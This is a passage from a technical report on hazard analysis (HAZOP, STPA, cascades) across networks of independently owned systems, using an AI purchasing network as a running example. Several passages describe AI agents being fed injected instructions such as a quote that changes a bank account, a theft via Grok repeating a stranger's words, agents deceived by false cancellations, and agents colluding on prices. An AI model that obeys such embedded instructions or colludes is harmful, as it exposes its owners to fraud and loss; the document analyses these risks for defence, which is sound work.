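The total of 364 is also easy to misread because it depends heavily on how many systems the command centre can pass a fault to. A recount from the tables in Redmond's appendix shows that all the chains start from just 23 faulty messages, sent by five systems. The fault passes straight from one system to another in 87 chains and goes through the command centre in the other 277. Redmond noticed that many of the hazards were very similar and recommended that a later version of the program group them.

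He then added an imaginary sensor with one possible fault, a false report of a missile launch. He ran the search again without editing any other system's records and found 18 more hazards. In the tables, the false report can lead the command centre to give three wrong orders: to point a radar at a target, to fire over the data network, or to fire by voice. Each order can cause harm in six recorded ways, which gives the 18 hazards. If the command centre waited for a second sensor to confirm a launch before giving any order, that one safeguard would act on all of them.

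The case shows that the procedure runs and takes little effort to update. It doesn't show how many hazards the procedure misses, because there was no independent list to compare with the results. Redmond says that the simplified, made-up data don't affect the validity of the case study. That is fair for testing whether the program can join records into chains, but not for testing whether it finds real hazards that engineers would otherwise overlook. The hazard he considered most significant, a system labelling a friendly aircraft or rocket as a threat, was already familiar. Patriot missile batteries had confused aircraft with cruise missiles several times, and he expected that the Missile Defense Agency was already working on the problem.

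The links in the records also use only two of the 13 guide words, "commission" and "subtle incorrect". One likely reason is that the list of mishaps covers harm done by the defenders' own radar beams, exhaust, missiles and laser, but not a hostile missile getting through. A late or missing order to fire would be disastrous for the people under that missile, yet the records don't connect it to any mishap. The analyst of the purchasing network would make the same mistake by listing wrong payments as a mishap but not "the factory runs out of wire".

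### How quickly combinations grow

Each record in the case study names a single faulty input. The procedure also allows records with several, which are needed to describe some accidents. In the Überlingen mid-air collision, the danger came from the combination of the controller's instruction and the TCAS advice, each of which was safe to follow on its own.

Suppose a system has *n* inputs and the analyst uses *g* guide words. The number of ways for *k* inputs to go wrong at once, with one deviation each, is

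C(n, k) × gᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* inputs from *n*. The last column of the table applies this to three of the buying agent's inputs.

| Inputs wrong at once | 10 inputs, 10 guide words | 3 inputs, 13 guide words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 39 |
| 2 | 4,500 | 507 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 2,197 |

Redmond gives 9,000 and 720,000 for the second and third rows of the middle column. He counts different orders separately, so "late price and missing date" and "missing date and late price" are two cases in his figures, though a team filling in a worksheet would treat them as one.

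Even with the correction, checking every combination takes too long. At five minutes per case, the 100 single deviations in one system take about a day, the 4,500 pairs take 375 hours, and the 120,000 triples take 10,000 hours. The team has to choose which pairs to study, and it can start with those where one input serves as a check on another. Suppose the buying agent compares each quote with the market price from the data company. If only the quote is too high, the agent rejects it. If only the market price is too high, the agent may think a fair quote is a bargain, but it still pays a fair price. If both are too high, it overpays and raises no alarm. The two errors could easily occur together, because the selling agent bases its quotes on the same data.

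### Variants from quarries and mines

Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden have adapted these ideas for quarries and mines where driverless vehicles work near people. *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, by Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, analyses eight systems at an electric quarry and rewords the guide words to fit messages. "More" can mean that a message reaches too many receivers or arrives twice, and "reverse" means that the sender and receiver are swapped. One row of the worksheet covers a driverless hauler that receives the wrong route and enters an area where people are working.

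They then drew fault trees, which work back from an unwanted event through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Their three starting events were human injury, machine damage and a failed mission. They concluded from the trees that communication failure was the weakest point, but they give no probabilities to support that ranking. Some of their remedies are also weak. For the wrong route, they list a mistaken human command as a possible cause and recommend an efficient networking protocol, which would not prevent or correct a mistaken command.

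In *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat compared two designs for transferring a driverless hauler from central control to a hand-held remote. They drew the sequence of messages in each design, and a short program copied every message into a worksheet. They applied the guide word "other than" to the message that connects the remote to a particular hauler and found a serious hazard, in which the wrong hauler connects and starts to move where people may be working. They also found that in both designs a hauler could leave central control before the remote had connected, possibly with no working emergency stop. This is probably the most useful result from the group, because the team could still change the design on paper. But the researchers say that their diagrams left out each machine's state, and that failures passing through several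 systems were hard to find.

CompHAT, a technique that uses no guide words, traces failures through several systems. It takes fault trees and similar analyses that engineers have already made for each system, and a program links them where a fault in one system affects another. Ali and Punnekkat applied it to an underground mine in *Composite Hazard Analysis of System of Systems for Mixed-traffic Automation*. In one chain of failures, outdated software in the traffic management system fails, the driverless machines lose contact with that system, and a collision may follow. The program also shows where a safeguard in one system could cover a fault in another. It accepts only three kinds of analysis, and its full diagram can have hundreds of points.

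A fourth approach classifies hazards by the roles people and machines play in them. Adach, Ali and colleagues applied a hazard ontology to three quarry scenarios in *Hazard Analysis on a System of Systems using the Hazard Ontology*. The ontology is a fixed set of concepts, such as "initiating event" and "mishap victim", and the relationships between them. In one scenario, a dump truck can't detect a worker in bad weather and hits them. In another, a truck loses its wireless signal and an excavator collides with it. Naming the victim each time is a good habit, particularly for networks that can harm outsiders. But Adach and colleagues report that the approach produced a vast amount of data, and an experienced site manager might well have listed the accidents they describe without it.

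None of the four studies compares its results with an independent list of hazards or with what another method found at the same site, so they don't show which variant is best. Their sites also had central control, so the analysts could expect to learn how every machine worked. But the manufacturer's bank is unlikely to share its fault trees, so CompHAT is a poor choice for the purchasing network. The message worksheet is more practical because the manufacturer can fill in its half alone.

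### The buying agent's worksheet

Take three of the buying agent's inputs: the quote from the selling agent, the delivery date from the carrier's booking agent and the payment confirmation from the bank. With 13 guide words, they give 39 single deviations. There are fewer than 39 different questions, because "none" and "omission" both amount to a missing message here. Seven completed rows might look like this:

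| Input and guide word | What arrives | What the buying agent does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote, part of | A price without the delivery charge | Accepts it as the full price | The manufacturer pays more than its limit |
| Quote, subtle incorrect | A price per pound that looks like a price per kilogram | Values an order worth about €88,000 at €40,000 | The order goes through without the purchasing manager's approval |
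| Quote, more | A price far above the market | Rejects it and asks again | None, unless stock is already low |
| Delivery date, omission | Nothing | Assumes the order is lost and places another | Two loads of wire arrive |
| Delivery date, early | A date for an order that the supplier hasn't accepted yet | Stops looking for other suppliers | The factory runs out of wire |
| Payment confirmation, late | A confirmation after the agent's deadline | Tells the bank to pay again | The manufacturer pays twice |
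| Payment confirmation, commission | A confirmation of a payment that the bank didn't make | Closes the invoice | The supplier goes unpaid and stops deliveries |

The duplicate order and the duplicate payment both happen because an agent treats a missing reply as a failure and tries again. The manufacturer can make its agent ask whether the first attempt went through before trying again, and can give every order and payment a reference number so that the receiver can recognise a repeat.

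The price per pound shows why the analyst should keep an input even when no sender seems able to get it wrong. The selling agent quoted correctly in its own units, so the supplier's list of faulty outputs wouldn't include this quote. The other owners may not supply any list, so the manufacturer can assume that each of them can send all 13 kinds of fault. This assumption is pessimistic, but it adds no rows to the worksheet.

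### When the message is ordinary language

The worksheet treats a quote as a price with a few details, but a quote between AI agents may be a paragraph of text. For example, the selling agent might write that wire costs €8.60 a kilogram, that the purchasing manager has already approved the larger quantity of 9,000 kilograms, and that the deposit should go to the supplier's new bank account. The price is correct, but the manager never approved that quantity, and the sentence about the account is an instruction in a message that should contain only an offer.

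Two of the 13 guide words come close to covering this. "As well as" prompts the team to imagine a quote with something extra in it, and "subtle incorrect" an undetectable falsehood. Neither specifies the extra material or the falsehood, so the team can't fill in the rest of the row. If a missile defence system misidentifies a target's type, the team has only a few wrong types to consider. There is no such limit on the false claims or improper requests a paragraph can contain, and the agent's response depends on the details. For example, it might ignore a request to change the delivery address but obey one to change the bank account.

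An agent can also respond differently to the same message. In the scheduling experiments by Chugh and colleagues, a false claim that a meeting was cancelled deceived some receiving agents in only a minority of runs. A worksheet entry such as "the agent pays again" would be misleading if the agent does so only sometimes. Redmond's procedure can account for this, since every link in a chain carries a probability, but somebody has to estimate that probability and revise it when the model changes. A few trials aren't enough, because an agent that gives a harmful response once in every 20 runs on average has about a 60% chance of giving none in ten runs.

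Software agents are easier to test than destroyers. The manufacturer can disable payments and orders, test its buying agent on each of the 39 deviations hundreds of times, and record what it does. A HAZOP team normally has to work out the response by discussion. The trials cover only the wordings that somebody tried, so they work better for a missing confirmation than for a persuasive lie, which can be worded in many ways.

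### Extra guide words or stricter messages

One response is to add guide words for language, which could include "instructs" (the message contains an instruction that doesn't belong in that type of message), "presumes" (it rests on a false assumption) and "quotes" (it repeats someone else's words). Adding these three would raise the buying agent's single deviations from 39 to 48 and its pairs of deviations from 507 to 768.

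A rough test is to try these words on failures that have already happened between agents. "Quotes" would have prompted Bankrbot's developers to ask what it would do if Grok repeated a stranger's words, which is how the theft worked. "Presumes" covers the false cancellation. The existing word "part of" covers the price limit that disappears when one agent passes a task to another. None of the words would have helped with agents that agree to keep prices high. They also wouldn't have helped with the assistants who received different times for the same meeting, because each conversation could look normal on its own.

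Two successes out of five is a modest result, and the test was easy because the words were simple to think of once those failures were known. A fairer test would be to fix the list now and count how many future failures it would have led someone to consider. Even when a guide word raises the right question, the team still has to answer it. For "instructs", the useful answer is a rule that applies whatever the wording, such as "no quote can change a bank account or a spending limit".

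The other response is to restrict what a message can contain. The manufacturer could accept quotes only as a form with fields for the item, quantity, unit, price, currency, delivery charge and expiry time. The unit field would show that a price is per pound, and a missing delivery charge would be obvious. The form would have no field for a false approval or a new bank account. If the supplier won't fill in a form, the manufacturer can have a separate model copy those details from the supplier's message and pass only them to the buying agent. That model might copy a price wrongly, or be tricked by the message into doing so, but the result would be a wrong value in a known field, which the original 13 guide words can handle.

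For routine purchases, stricter messages are probably better than extra guide words, because they remove hazards that the guide words only help identify. But the supplier can then no longer offer a slightly thinner wire at a discount or explain that a strike may delay the lorry, and dealing with such things is much of the reason for using an AI agent. A free-text "notes" field would restore that flexibility and most of the hazards with it. The manufacturer could send notes to a person instead, if there are few enough to read. A strict format also can't ensure that the contents are true, so a supplier that wants to hurry the buyer can still enter an expiry time of ten minutes from now.

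Neither response helps when every message is correct. Downes and Chung simulated an unmanned aircraft and another aircraft on converging paths, starting half a nautical mile apart. Both followed the rules of the air, yet in one run they passed within about 449 feet of each other, which could count as an unsafe near miss. A different starting angle triggered the unmanned aircraft's emergency manoeuvre, and the gap was about 1,788 feet. The buying agent's hold on orders and the selling agent's one-hour quotes create a similar hazard, which has no row in the worksheet because no message deviates.

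## Analysing commands and feedback across organisations

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find hazards that arise when every message is correct, because it starts from commands instead of faulty messages. The analyst works out when each command would be dangerous, and then why someone might give it then. For example, the buying agent's "hold this order" is dangerous if the hold lasts until the factory runs out of wire. An analyst can identify that hazard without finding a fault.

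### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out the method in four steps:

1. Choose the losses to prevent and list the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is anything that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, such as an injury, a leaked secret or wasted money. Each hazard, turned round, gives a constraint: "aircraft come too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".
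2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back.
3. Take each command, which STPA calls a control action, and look for four ways it could cause a hazard. The controller may fail to give it, may give it when it is dangerous, may give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or may stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out what could lead a controller to do this. Also consider how a controller could give a safe command that the receiver doesn't carry out.

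A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Each has a process model, its picture of whatever it controls, which it updates from feedback. Many accidents begin with an incorrect process model. In the handbook's account of the Mars Polar Lander, sensors on the spacecraft's legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded. The software interpreted these as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the sequence from misleading feedback to an incorrect process model to an unsafe command. The software met its requirements. Engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had included them in those requirements.

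Another of the handbook's examples involves two owners. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The cars' engines were off while they were on ferries, so the device disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could remove them. An analyst who looked for broken parts would find none in the cars or the ferries. With STPA, the analyst would ask when "disable the car" could be harmful, and might answer "while something else is carrying it", although the method doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of ferries.

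### When nobody is at the top

Height on the diagram shows authority, with commands going down and feedback going up. In the handbook's example, airlines all want to land in Chicago at 5 pm, and air traffic control, placed above them, keeps the aircraft apart. Adding a controller is a natural way to settle conflicts between parts, but the five owners in the purchasing network haven't agreed to obey one.

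STPA can still be used. The handbook allows several controllers at the same level, with horizontal arrows for messages that aren't commands. It also counts regulation, the courts, insurance and self-interest as forms of control. The analyst could therefore draw a court above the manufacturer and the supplier, although it would act only after a loss, and only if somebody sued. An arrow on the diagram means only that one party can send another a command, not that the other will obey. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to reveal a problem, such as two controllers who can give the same receiver conflicting commands, as the air traffic controller and TCAS did at Überlingen.

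The difficulty comes in assigning the constraints. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. If the manufacturer followed this strictly, it would include little beyond its own buying agent and leave out most of the hazards that matter. The analyst therefore has to draw the wider network and accept that some constraints can only be requests to other organisations.

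### Trucks in a platoon

In *Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems-of-Systems Based on Systems Thinking*, Axelsson and Kobetski adapted STPA and STECA, a related method for early designs, to systems of systems. Their general diagram has the constituent systems at the bottom, each with an added part that lets it cooperate. A coordinator is above them, and the owners and an organisation responsible for the whole are at the top. The method produces requirements for each constituent that assume little about how its owner builds it. Analysts leave out risks that a constituent would have on its own.

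They tried this on truck platooning, in which a person drives the lead truck and the others follow closely under automatic control to save fuel. They published two of the risks in full:

| | Someone is injured | The trucks don't save fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The gap between trucks is too short | The gap is too long |
| Unsafe control action | A follower accelerates when the gap is already at its minimum | A follower doesn't accelerate when the gap is at its maximum |
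| Possible cause | The distance sensor is wrong | The lead truck accelerates faster than a heavier follower can |
| Requirement | Each truck checks its distance against a second source, and returns to manual driving if the two differ | The trucks line up with the slowest to accelerate in front, or the follower reports that it can't keep up and the leader eases off |

Reducing one hazard can worsen the other, as Axelsson and Kobetski point out. An analyst who considered only injuries could space the trucks so far apart that nobody saved any fuel. The requirement that the leader ease off also puts one truck at a slight disadvantage to benefit another. If the trucks have different owners, someone has to make this a condition of joining.

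Axelsson and Kobetski found that the approach worked well, but they describe their case as an initial validation and don't compare the results with those of another method. Their model also includes an organisation responsible for the whole system of systems, so the case doesn't show what happens without one.

### Trouble at an automated quarry

Baumgart and colleagues, who used a worksheet of messages to identify the hazard that the wrong hauler could connect to a remote control, had a harder time with STPA. In *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat (2018) reported "certain inadequacies" after trying it on an automated quarry. In *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS*, they reported trouble completing the analysis because it took too much work. They had the same trouble with failure mode and effects analysis, which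 lists the ways each component can fail.

Engineers had given them detailed plans, and a control structure containing everything in the plans was too complicated to use. The plans also left out some commands, such as a manager waving a hand. Software updates could change how a machine behaved after the team had analysed it. The team responded with three simplifications:

- Draw each constituent system as a single box.
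- Describe how people use the system, and analyse only the signals that these uses involve.
- Check separately for signals that change at the same time.

With the last check, they saw signs of trouble when two parties tried to change the state of the same machine at once.

*A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems* applies STPA to a simplified handover of a hauler from the central server to a remote control, and identifies 15 unsafe control actions. For example, the server might approve a handover by mistake, and the hauler might then move with nobody in control.

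The team then modelled the same handover as a Petri net, a diagram in which markers move from one state to another as events occur. In one simulation, the hauler had markers in both the "automatic" and "remote" states. A real hauler can't be in both, but the result pointed to the possibility that an operator might hand back control by mistake and immediately ask for it again while the server's command to return to automatic mode was still on its way. The server's record of who was in control could then differ from the hauler's. The team had missed this in the STPA table, where they had rated a late request for control as harmless.

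The researchers concluded that STPA is essentially suited to "static monolithic systems". The University of York's guidance page *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* repeats the quarry case and the question of whether STPA can deal with emergent behaviour.

STPA could have revealed the conflict, because its prompts include commands in the wrong order and its scenarios include delays and controllers with a wrong picture of the situation. An analyst could have found it by writing "the operator requests control while the hauler is still changing mode". Axelsson and Kobetski's version explicitly tells the analyst to look for conflicting commands from other controllers. But Baumgart and colleagues, who know these machines well, missed the conflict when they took one control action at a time. A reasonable compromise is to use STPA and add their check for simultaneous changes. They warn that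 Petri nets become complex as systems are added, and that it is hard to show that a net is correct, so simulating a few critical handovers is more practical than simulating everything.

The same team's later process, SafeSoS, organises the information before the analysis begins. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, divide it into three levels:

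| Level | What the team records | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Macro: the whole and its surroundings | The boundary, the ways people use the system, working conditions, and anyone who might enter, including visitors and rescue teams | Stakeholders and developers |
| Meso: between constituents | Communication channels, interactions with people, and how one system's state depends on another's | System designers and safety engineers |
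| Micro: inside one constituent | Only the details that affect the whole, such as how a machine responds to a remote emergency stop | That system's developers, with help from safety engineers |

The team then applies HAZOP guide words at each level, where their meanings can differ. At the macro level, "more" might mean more machines than the site was planned for, and "late" might mean a late warning that someone has entered the site. At the meso level, "late" might mean a late report of a machine's position. Baumgart and colleagues say the exercise revealed many risks they might otherwise have overlooked, including some in the remote takeover, but they don't say how many.

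In the purchasing network, the manufacturer could complete most of the macro level and the micro level for its own agent, but only its own side of each meso-level interaction. The process would still be useful, because an empty micro-level entry for the bank would show what the manufacturer didn't know.

### STPA applied to AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses an AI research agent working inside the company that developed it, and finds technical, human and organisational causes of possible losses. Mylius argues that AI companies need some systematic method because it is otherwise hard to tell what they have missed, but doesn't claim that only STPA could find these causes. To answer objections about cost, Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have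 prevented at least four major incidents.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct a similar setting, a coding agent inside a typical AI company, and analysed it with three methods. Using STECA, they found that the documents didn't assign some powers to anyone, such as the power to pause a system. Using STPA, they found that a correct command to stop the agent could come too late because either the decision or the information behind it was slow. They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine how ordinary variations in work combine. The results suggested that several safeguards could weaken together as people made individually reasonable adjustments.

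STECA and STPA needed almost no adaptation. FRAM normally assumes that technology behaves consistently, so the researchers had to drop that assumption for the agent. They had no operational data and couldn't confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice.

The most practical example for the purchasing network is a much smaller system, the calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The agent can list events, change them and send emails. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues, so the tools together reveal private information even though each one works correctly.

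Doshi and colleagues asked what each affected person valued, and turned those values into losses. The user values privacy, and the meeting's attendees value prompt news of changes. They then wrote rules for software outside the agent to check before each use of a tool. The rules can block an action, require one, allow one without confirmation, or make the agent ask the user first. One rule, for example, keeps private details out of emails to people who weren't invited to the meeting, and another requires an email to every attendee after a change.

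A program that searched all sequences of actions up to a fixed length quickly found leaks when there were no rules, and found none when the rules applied. The search tested a formal model, and the researchers hadn't yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent. The rules also depend on labels that show which data are private and what each tool can do. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but Doshi and colleagues say an open market would need extra ways to establish trust. The manufacturer would face this problem with anything the selling agent labelled "confirmed".

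*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) extends STPA to an AI tool that itself carries out STPA, treating the model, its automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), participants mapped who controls and oversees algorithms used by public bodies, and safety engineers used the maps in a full analysis. The researchers limited participants to mapping because the full method was too complex. The manufacturer could ask the supplier and the carrier for the same limited help, which would take each perhaps an afternoon. None of these studies tested STPA on agents that separate companies were actually running.

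### Comparisons and agreement between analysts

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the comparisons made so far, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, along with many more, and cost much less. Independent evidence is more mixed. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA and two older methods to find safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective but took the longest.

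*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with three newer methods, including FRAM. Measured against a benchmark analysis, STPA identified the largest share of the expected risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But a different analyst applied each method, so STPA's results may partly reflect its analyst's skill.

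Agreement between analysts matters because everything in STPA depends on the control structure, which they may draw differently. Hulme and Stanton's *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reports on 30 experts who used three methods to analyse past accidents. One of these was CAST, which uses the same accident model as STPA. All three methods showed only weak to moderate reliability, although analysts agreed with each other significantly more when they used CAST. Agreement about future hazards may well be lower, because analysts have no known accident to explain.

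More detailed instructions probably help. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes how a fixed series of modelling steps made the researchers return to their sources and check details, though they didn't test whether other analysts would produce the same diagram. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives the last step a formal structure, partly so that reviewers can find missing scenarios. For the purchasing network, an easy precaution is to have two people draw the control structure separately and compare their drawings before filling in any tables.

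### The purchasing network's control structure

The diagram has several short hierarchies side by side instead of a single one. The purchasing manager is at the top of the manufacturer's hierarchy, and sets the buying agent's limits and approves orders above €50,000. The buying agent is below the manager and reports its orders to the manager. The bank's payment service is below the agent, from which it receives payment instructions and to which it returns confirmations. The bank carries out these instructions only if its own rules allow it, so the manufacturer has authority over individual payments but not over the service.

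The supplier's staff are at the top of the second hierarchy, above the selling agent. The selling agent books lorries through the carrier's booking agent, which reports collection and delivery to both the supplier and the manufacturer. The carrier and the bank have their own managers, whom the manufacturer may never meet.

Horizontal arrows join the ladders. The buying and selling agents send each other quotes, acceptances and changes, but neither commands the other. The data company sends prices to both and receives no feedback about how they use them.

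The diagram shows that the buying agent can authorise a payment but has no dedicated channel for receiving the current terms, so it has to work them out from its correspondence.

### A payment after the terms have changed

The analyst applies the four ways to the control action "authorise payment":

| Way of being unsafe | When it causes a hazard | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The wire has arrived as agreed and payment is due | The supplier stops deliveries |
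| Given | The supplier's agent has changed the terms since the buying agent accepted them | The manufacturer pays for something it didn't agree to |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent authorises payment before the carrier has collected the wire | The manufacturer has paid and may receive nothing |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A standing authorisation continues after the contract ends | The manufacturer keeps paying |

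The second row could happen as follows:

1. On Monday, the buying agent accepts a quote for 4,500 kilograms of wire at €8.80 a kilogram, or €39,600 in all, payable on collection.
2. On Wednesday, the supplier runs short. The selling agent writes that 3,000 kilograms will leave this week and the rest "as soon as possible", with the full amount still payable on collection.
3. The buying agent files this as news about delivery and doesn't reply.
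4. On Thursday, the booking agent reports that the carrier has collected the wire.
5. The buying agent authorises €39,600.

The manufacturer has paid €13,200 for 1,500 kilograms of wire that has no delivery date. The order was under €50,000, so the purchasing manager never saw it. If the supplier's standard terms allow changes before collection and treat silence as acceptance, nothing has failed in the ordinary sense. The selling agent followed those terms, the carrier collected some wire, and the bank carried out a valid instruction.

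The analyst then looks for causes. The buying agent may treat an accepted quote as final, so its information about the order is out of date. The carrier's report may omit the weight. The selling agent may send new terms just as the buying agent authorises the old amount. Finally, the buying agent may notice the change and try to cancel the payment after the bank has already sent the money, in which case the command to cancel is safe but has no effect.

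Each owner could do something to prevent this:

| Owner | Constraint | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The buying agent must not authorise payment unless the current terms match those it accepted | The manufacturer, with a check between its agent and the bank |
| Supplier | The selling agent must mark every change of terms and must not treat silence as acceptance | The supplier, or the manufacturer through a contract |
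| Carrier | The booking agent must report the weight collected | The carrier, or the supplier as its customer |
| Bank | The payment service must let a payer cancel an instruction until a stated time | The bank, and perhaps its regulator |
| Data company | The service must mark corrected prices as corrections, since some orders may follow the published copper price | The data company, unless subscribers leave |

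Of these constraints, the party paying for the analysis can impose only the manufacturer's by itself. It could require the supplier to restate the quantity, total and delivery date on a form before each payment, and have ordinary software compare the answers with the accepted quote. If anything differed or no answer came, the software would block the payment and alert a person. Doshi and colleagues propose external rules of this kind, and this one would deal with both the out-of-date picture and the thin report.

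It wouldn't deal with messages that cross, because the selling agent could change the terms just after restating them. The supplier would have to promise that restated terms hold for, say, a day. If it refused, the manufacturer could insist on paying only after weighing the wire at the factory, but the supplier would then bear the risk of not being paid. Blocking payments too readily could also make the supplier stop deliveries, so, as with the gap between trucks, a constraint that guards against one loss can make another more likely.

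### Where AI agents strain the method

An engineer could look in the Mars lander's code for the condition that meant "landed", but an AI agent has no such line for "the current terms". Its picture of the task depends on its training and the messages in its context, and what it says it believes may not match what it does next. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises the question of whether STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, needs new tools because AI systems learn from examples instead of following written procedures. It also warns that as such an analysis becomes more detailed, people may more easily mistake passing it for being safe. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts have to reinterpret STPA's steps for controllers trained by trial and error.

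The manufacturer can avoid part of this problem by keeping the accepted terms in an ordinary database that the buying agent can read but not change. The payment check would use this database, so the analyst could inspect what the check relied on. The agent's own understanding of the situation would still matter for decisions that nothing else checks, such as whether to look for another supplier.

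Authority may also shift in ways the diagram doesn't show. The buying agent might pass invoice checking to a second agent, which might pass payment to a third. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) represents delegation as a number α between 0 and 1, the share of decision authority one agent transfers to another. At α = 0 the receiving agent only makes recommendations, and at α = 1 it acts without review. The number can differ by task and situation, so an analyst could record the highest value permitted for each control action. Values in between are harder to apply here because the framework blends the agent's choice with a standard one, which makes sense for a quantity of wire but not for a decision about whether to pay.

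*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies STPA's four categories to a model of several interacting agents and argues that safeguards have to be judged across changes in how agents delegate and form coalitions. This gives the manufacturer a reason to attach limits to the payment account instead of to a named agent. A €50,000 cap on payments without human approval would then apply whichever agent gave the instruction.

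Negotiation is the hardest part to fit. In a control structure, the designers make each controller responsible for enforcing certain constraints. The supplier, however, may benefit when the buying agent overlooks a change of terms, and has to correct the agent's picture only where the law or a contract requires it. The analyst can still apply the four ways a command can be unsafe to messages that create obligations. An acceptance can be missing, come when the terms are wrong, arrive after the quote has expired, or stay binding for too long. A missing acceptance is dangerous here because silence counts as acceptance under the supplier's terms, so the manufacturer might have its buying agent answer every change with an explicit "not accepted" until a check has approved it.

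## Tracing dependencies and cascades

A control structure shows who commands whom, so it leaves out companies that everyone relies on but that command nobody. If the buying agent and the selling agent run on the same provider's AI model, an outage there can stop both at once. Power, water and telecommunications engineers have long faced the same problem. They map dependence by recording what each system needs from the others to keep working.

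### Four types of dependence

The usual classification of interdependencies comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. Lewis and Petit explain its four types in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*. The examples here are invented.

| Type | What connects the systems | Infrastructure | Purchasing network |
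|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Goods or a resource | A water pump needs electricity | The factory needs the wire that the lorry brings |
| Cyber | Data or control signals | A grid control room needs a working data link | The buying agent needs the copper price |
| Geographic | Location, so that one local event can disrupt both | A power cable and a gas main cross the same bridge | Two agents' servers are in one data centre |
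| Logical | Anything else, mostly decisions about people and money | A utility postpones repairs after a price cap | The supplier stops deliveries to a customer over its credit limit |

Analysts easily miss geographic dependence because the two systems may exchange nothing, as with Redmond's proximity hazards. The logical category began as a place for whatever didn't fit the other three types of dependence, so it helps analysts least when they look for dependencies.

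Lewis and Petit also distinguish first-order from second-order dependence. A household depends directly on its electricity supplier and indirectly on whatever the supplier needs, such as fuel and telecommunications. To limit the work, they start with a whole region, find the systems that matter most to it, and inspect individual sites only within those systems. They still describe the analysis as complicated, slow and costly.

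### Cascades and common causes

In a cascade, one failure causes the next, whereas in a common-cause failure a single event causes several failures directly. If the selling agent stops and the buying agent hangs waiting for a reply, that is a cascade, and a time limit on waiting would break it. If both agents stop because their model provider is down, the time limit won't help, but a second provider might.

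Records of real failures often don't show whether one failure caused another or both had the same cause. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) analysed 10,942 automatic power-line outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. They treated outages less than an hour apart as one cascade. By that rule, each outage led on average to 0.55 more in cascades involving bad weather, and to 0.13 more in the rest. But a storm can bring down two lines twenty minutes apart without either affecting the other, and the rule would count the second outage as a consequence of the first. The researchers acknowledge this weakness.

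### The one-element rule

Grid operators plan to the N−1 criterion, which requires the network to keep working after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Checking this takes little computation, but checking combined losses takes far more. The utility's network had 614 lines, so testing the loss of each line would take 614 tests, while testing every pair would take 188,191 and every group of three over 38 million.

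The rule would give good protection if double failures were rare coincidences. Dobson and colleagues tested this. The utility had about 368 initial outage events a year, and there are 525,600 minutes in a year. If lines failed independently, the chance of a second failure within the three minutes or so that would make it part of the same event would be

1 − exp(−3 × 368 / 525,600) ≈ 0.002.

In the records, 8.4% of initial events were double outages, about forty times as many. In 84% of these, the two lines met at a substation or the same line failed twice, compared with about 3% for random pairs. Dobson and colleagues suspect that some substation equipment disconnects two lines for a single fault. An operator can deal with that by treating the shared equipment as one element and testing what happens when it is lost. The remaining double outages, on lines with no substation in common, are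 harder to foresee and more dangerous, since 25% of initial outages on separated lines led to further outages, compared with 16% on connected lines.

The rule also allows for only one unexpected event at a time. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a collapse that involved two. A broken wire disconnected a major line, which is the kind of loss the rule covers. A couple of minutes later, generation in the area dropped unexpectedly. Other lines overloaded, and one of them disconnected. The area lost its last two links to the rest of the grid and collapsed.

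### How far a cascade spreads

A simple model treats a cascade like a family tree. Suppose that each failure triggers *r* others on average. One initial failure leads to *r* failures in the next round, *r*² in the round after that, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

For *r* = 0.5 the total is 2, and for *r* = 0.95 it is 20. Small errors in *r* matter when it is near 1, since raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total. If *r* is above 1, a cascade may never stop.

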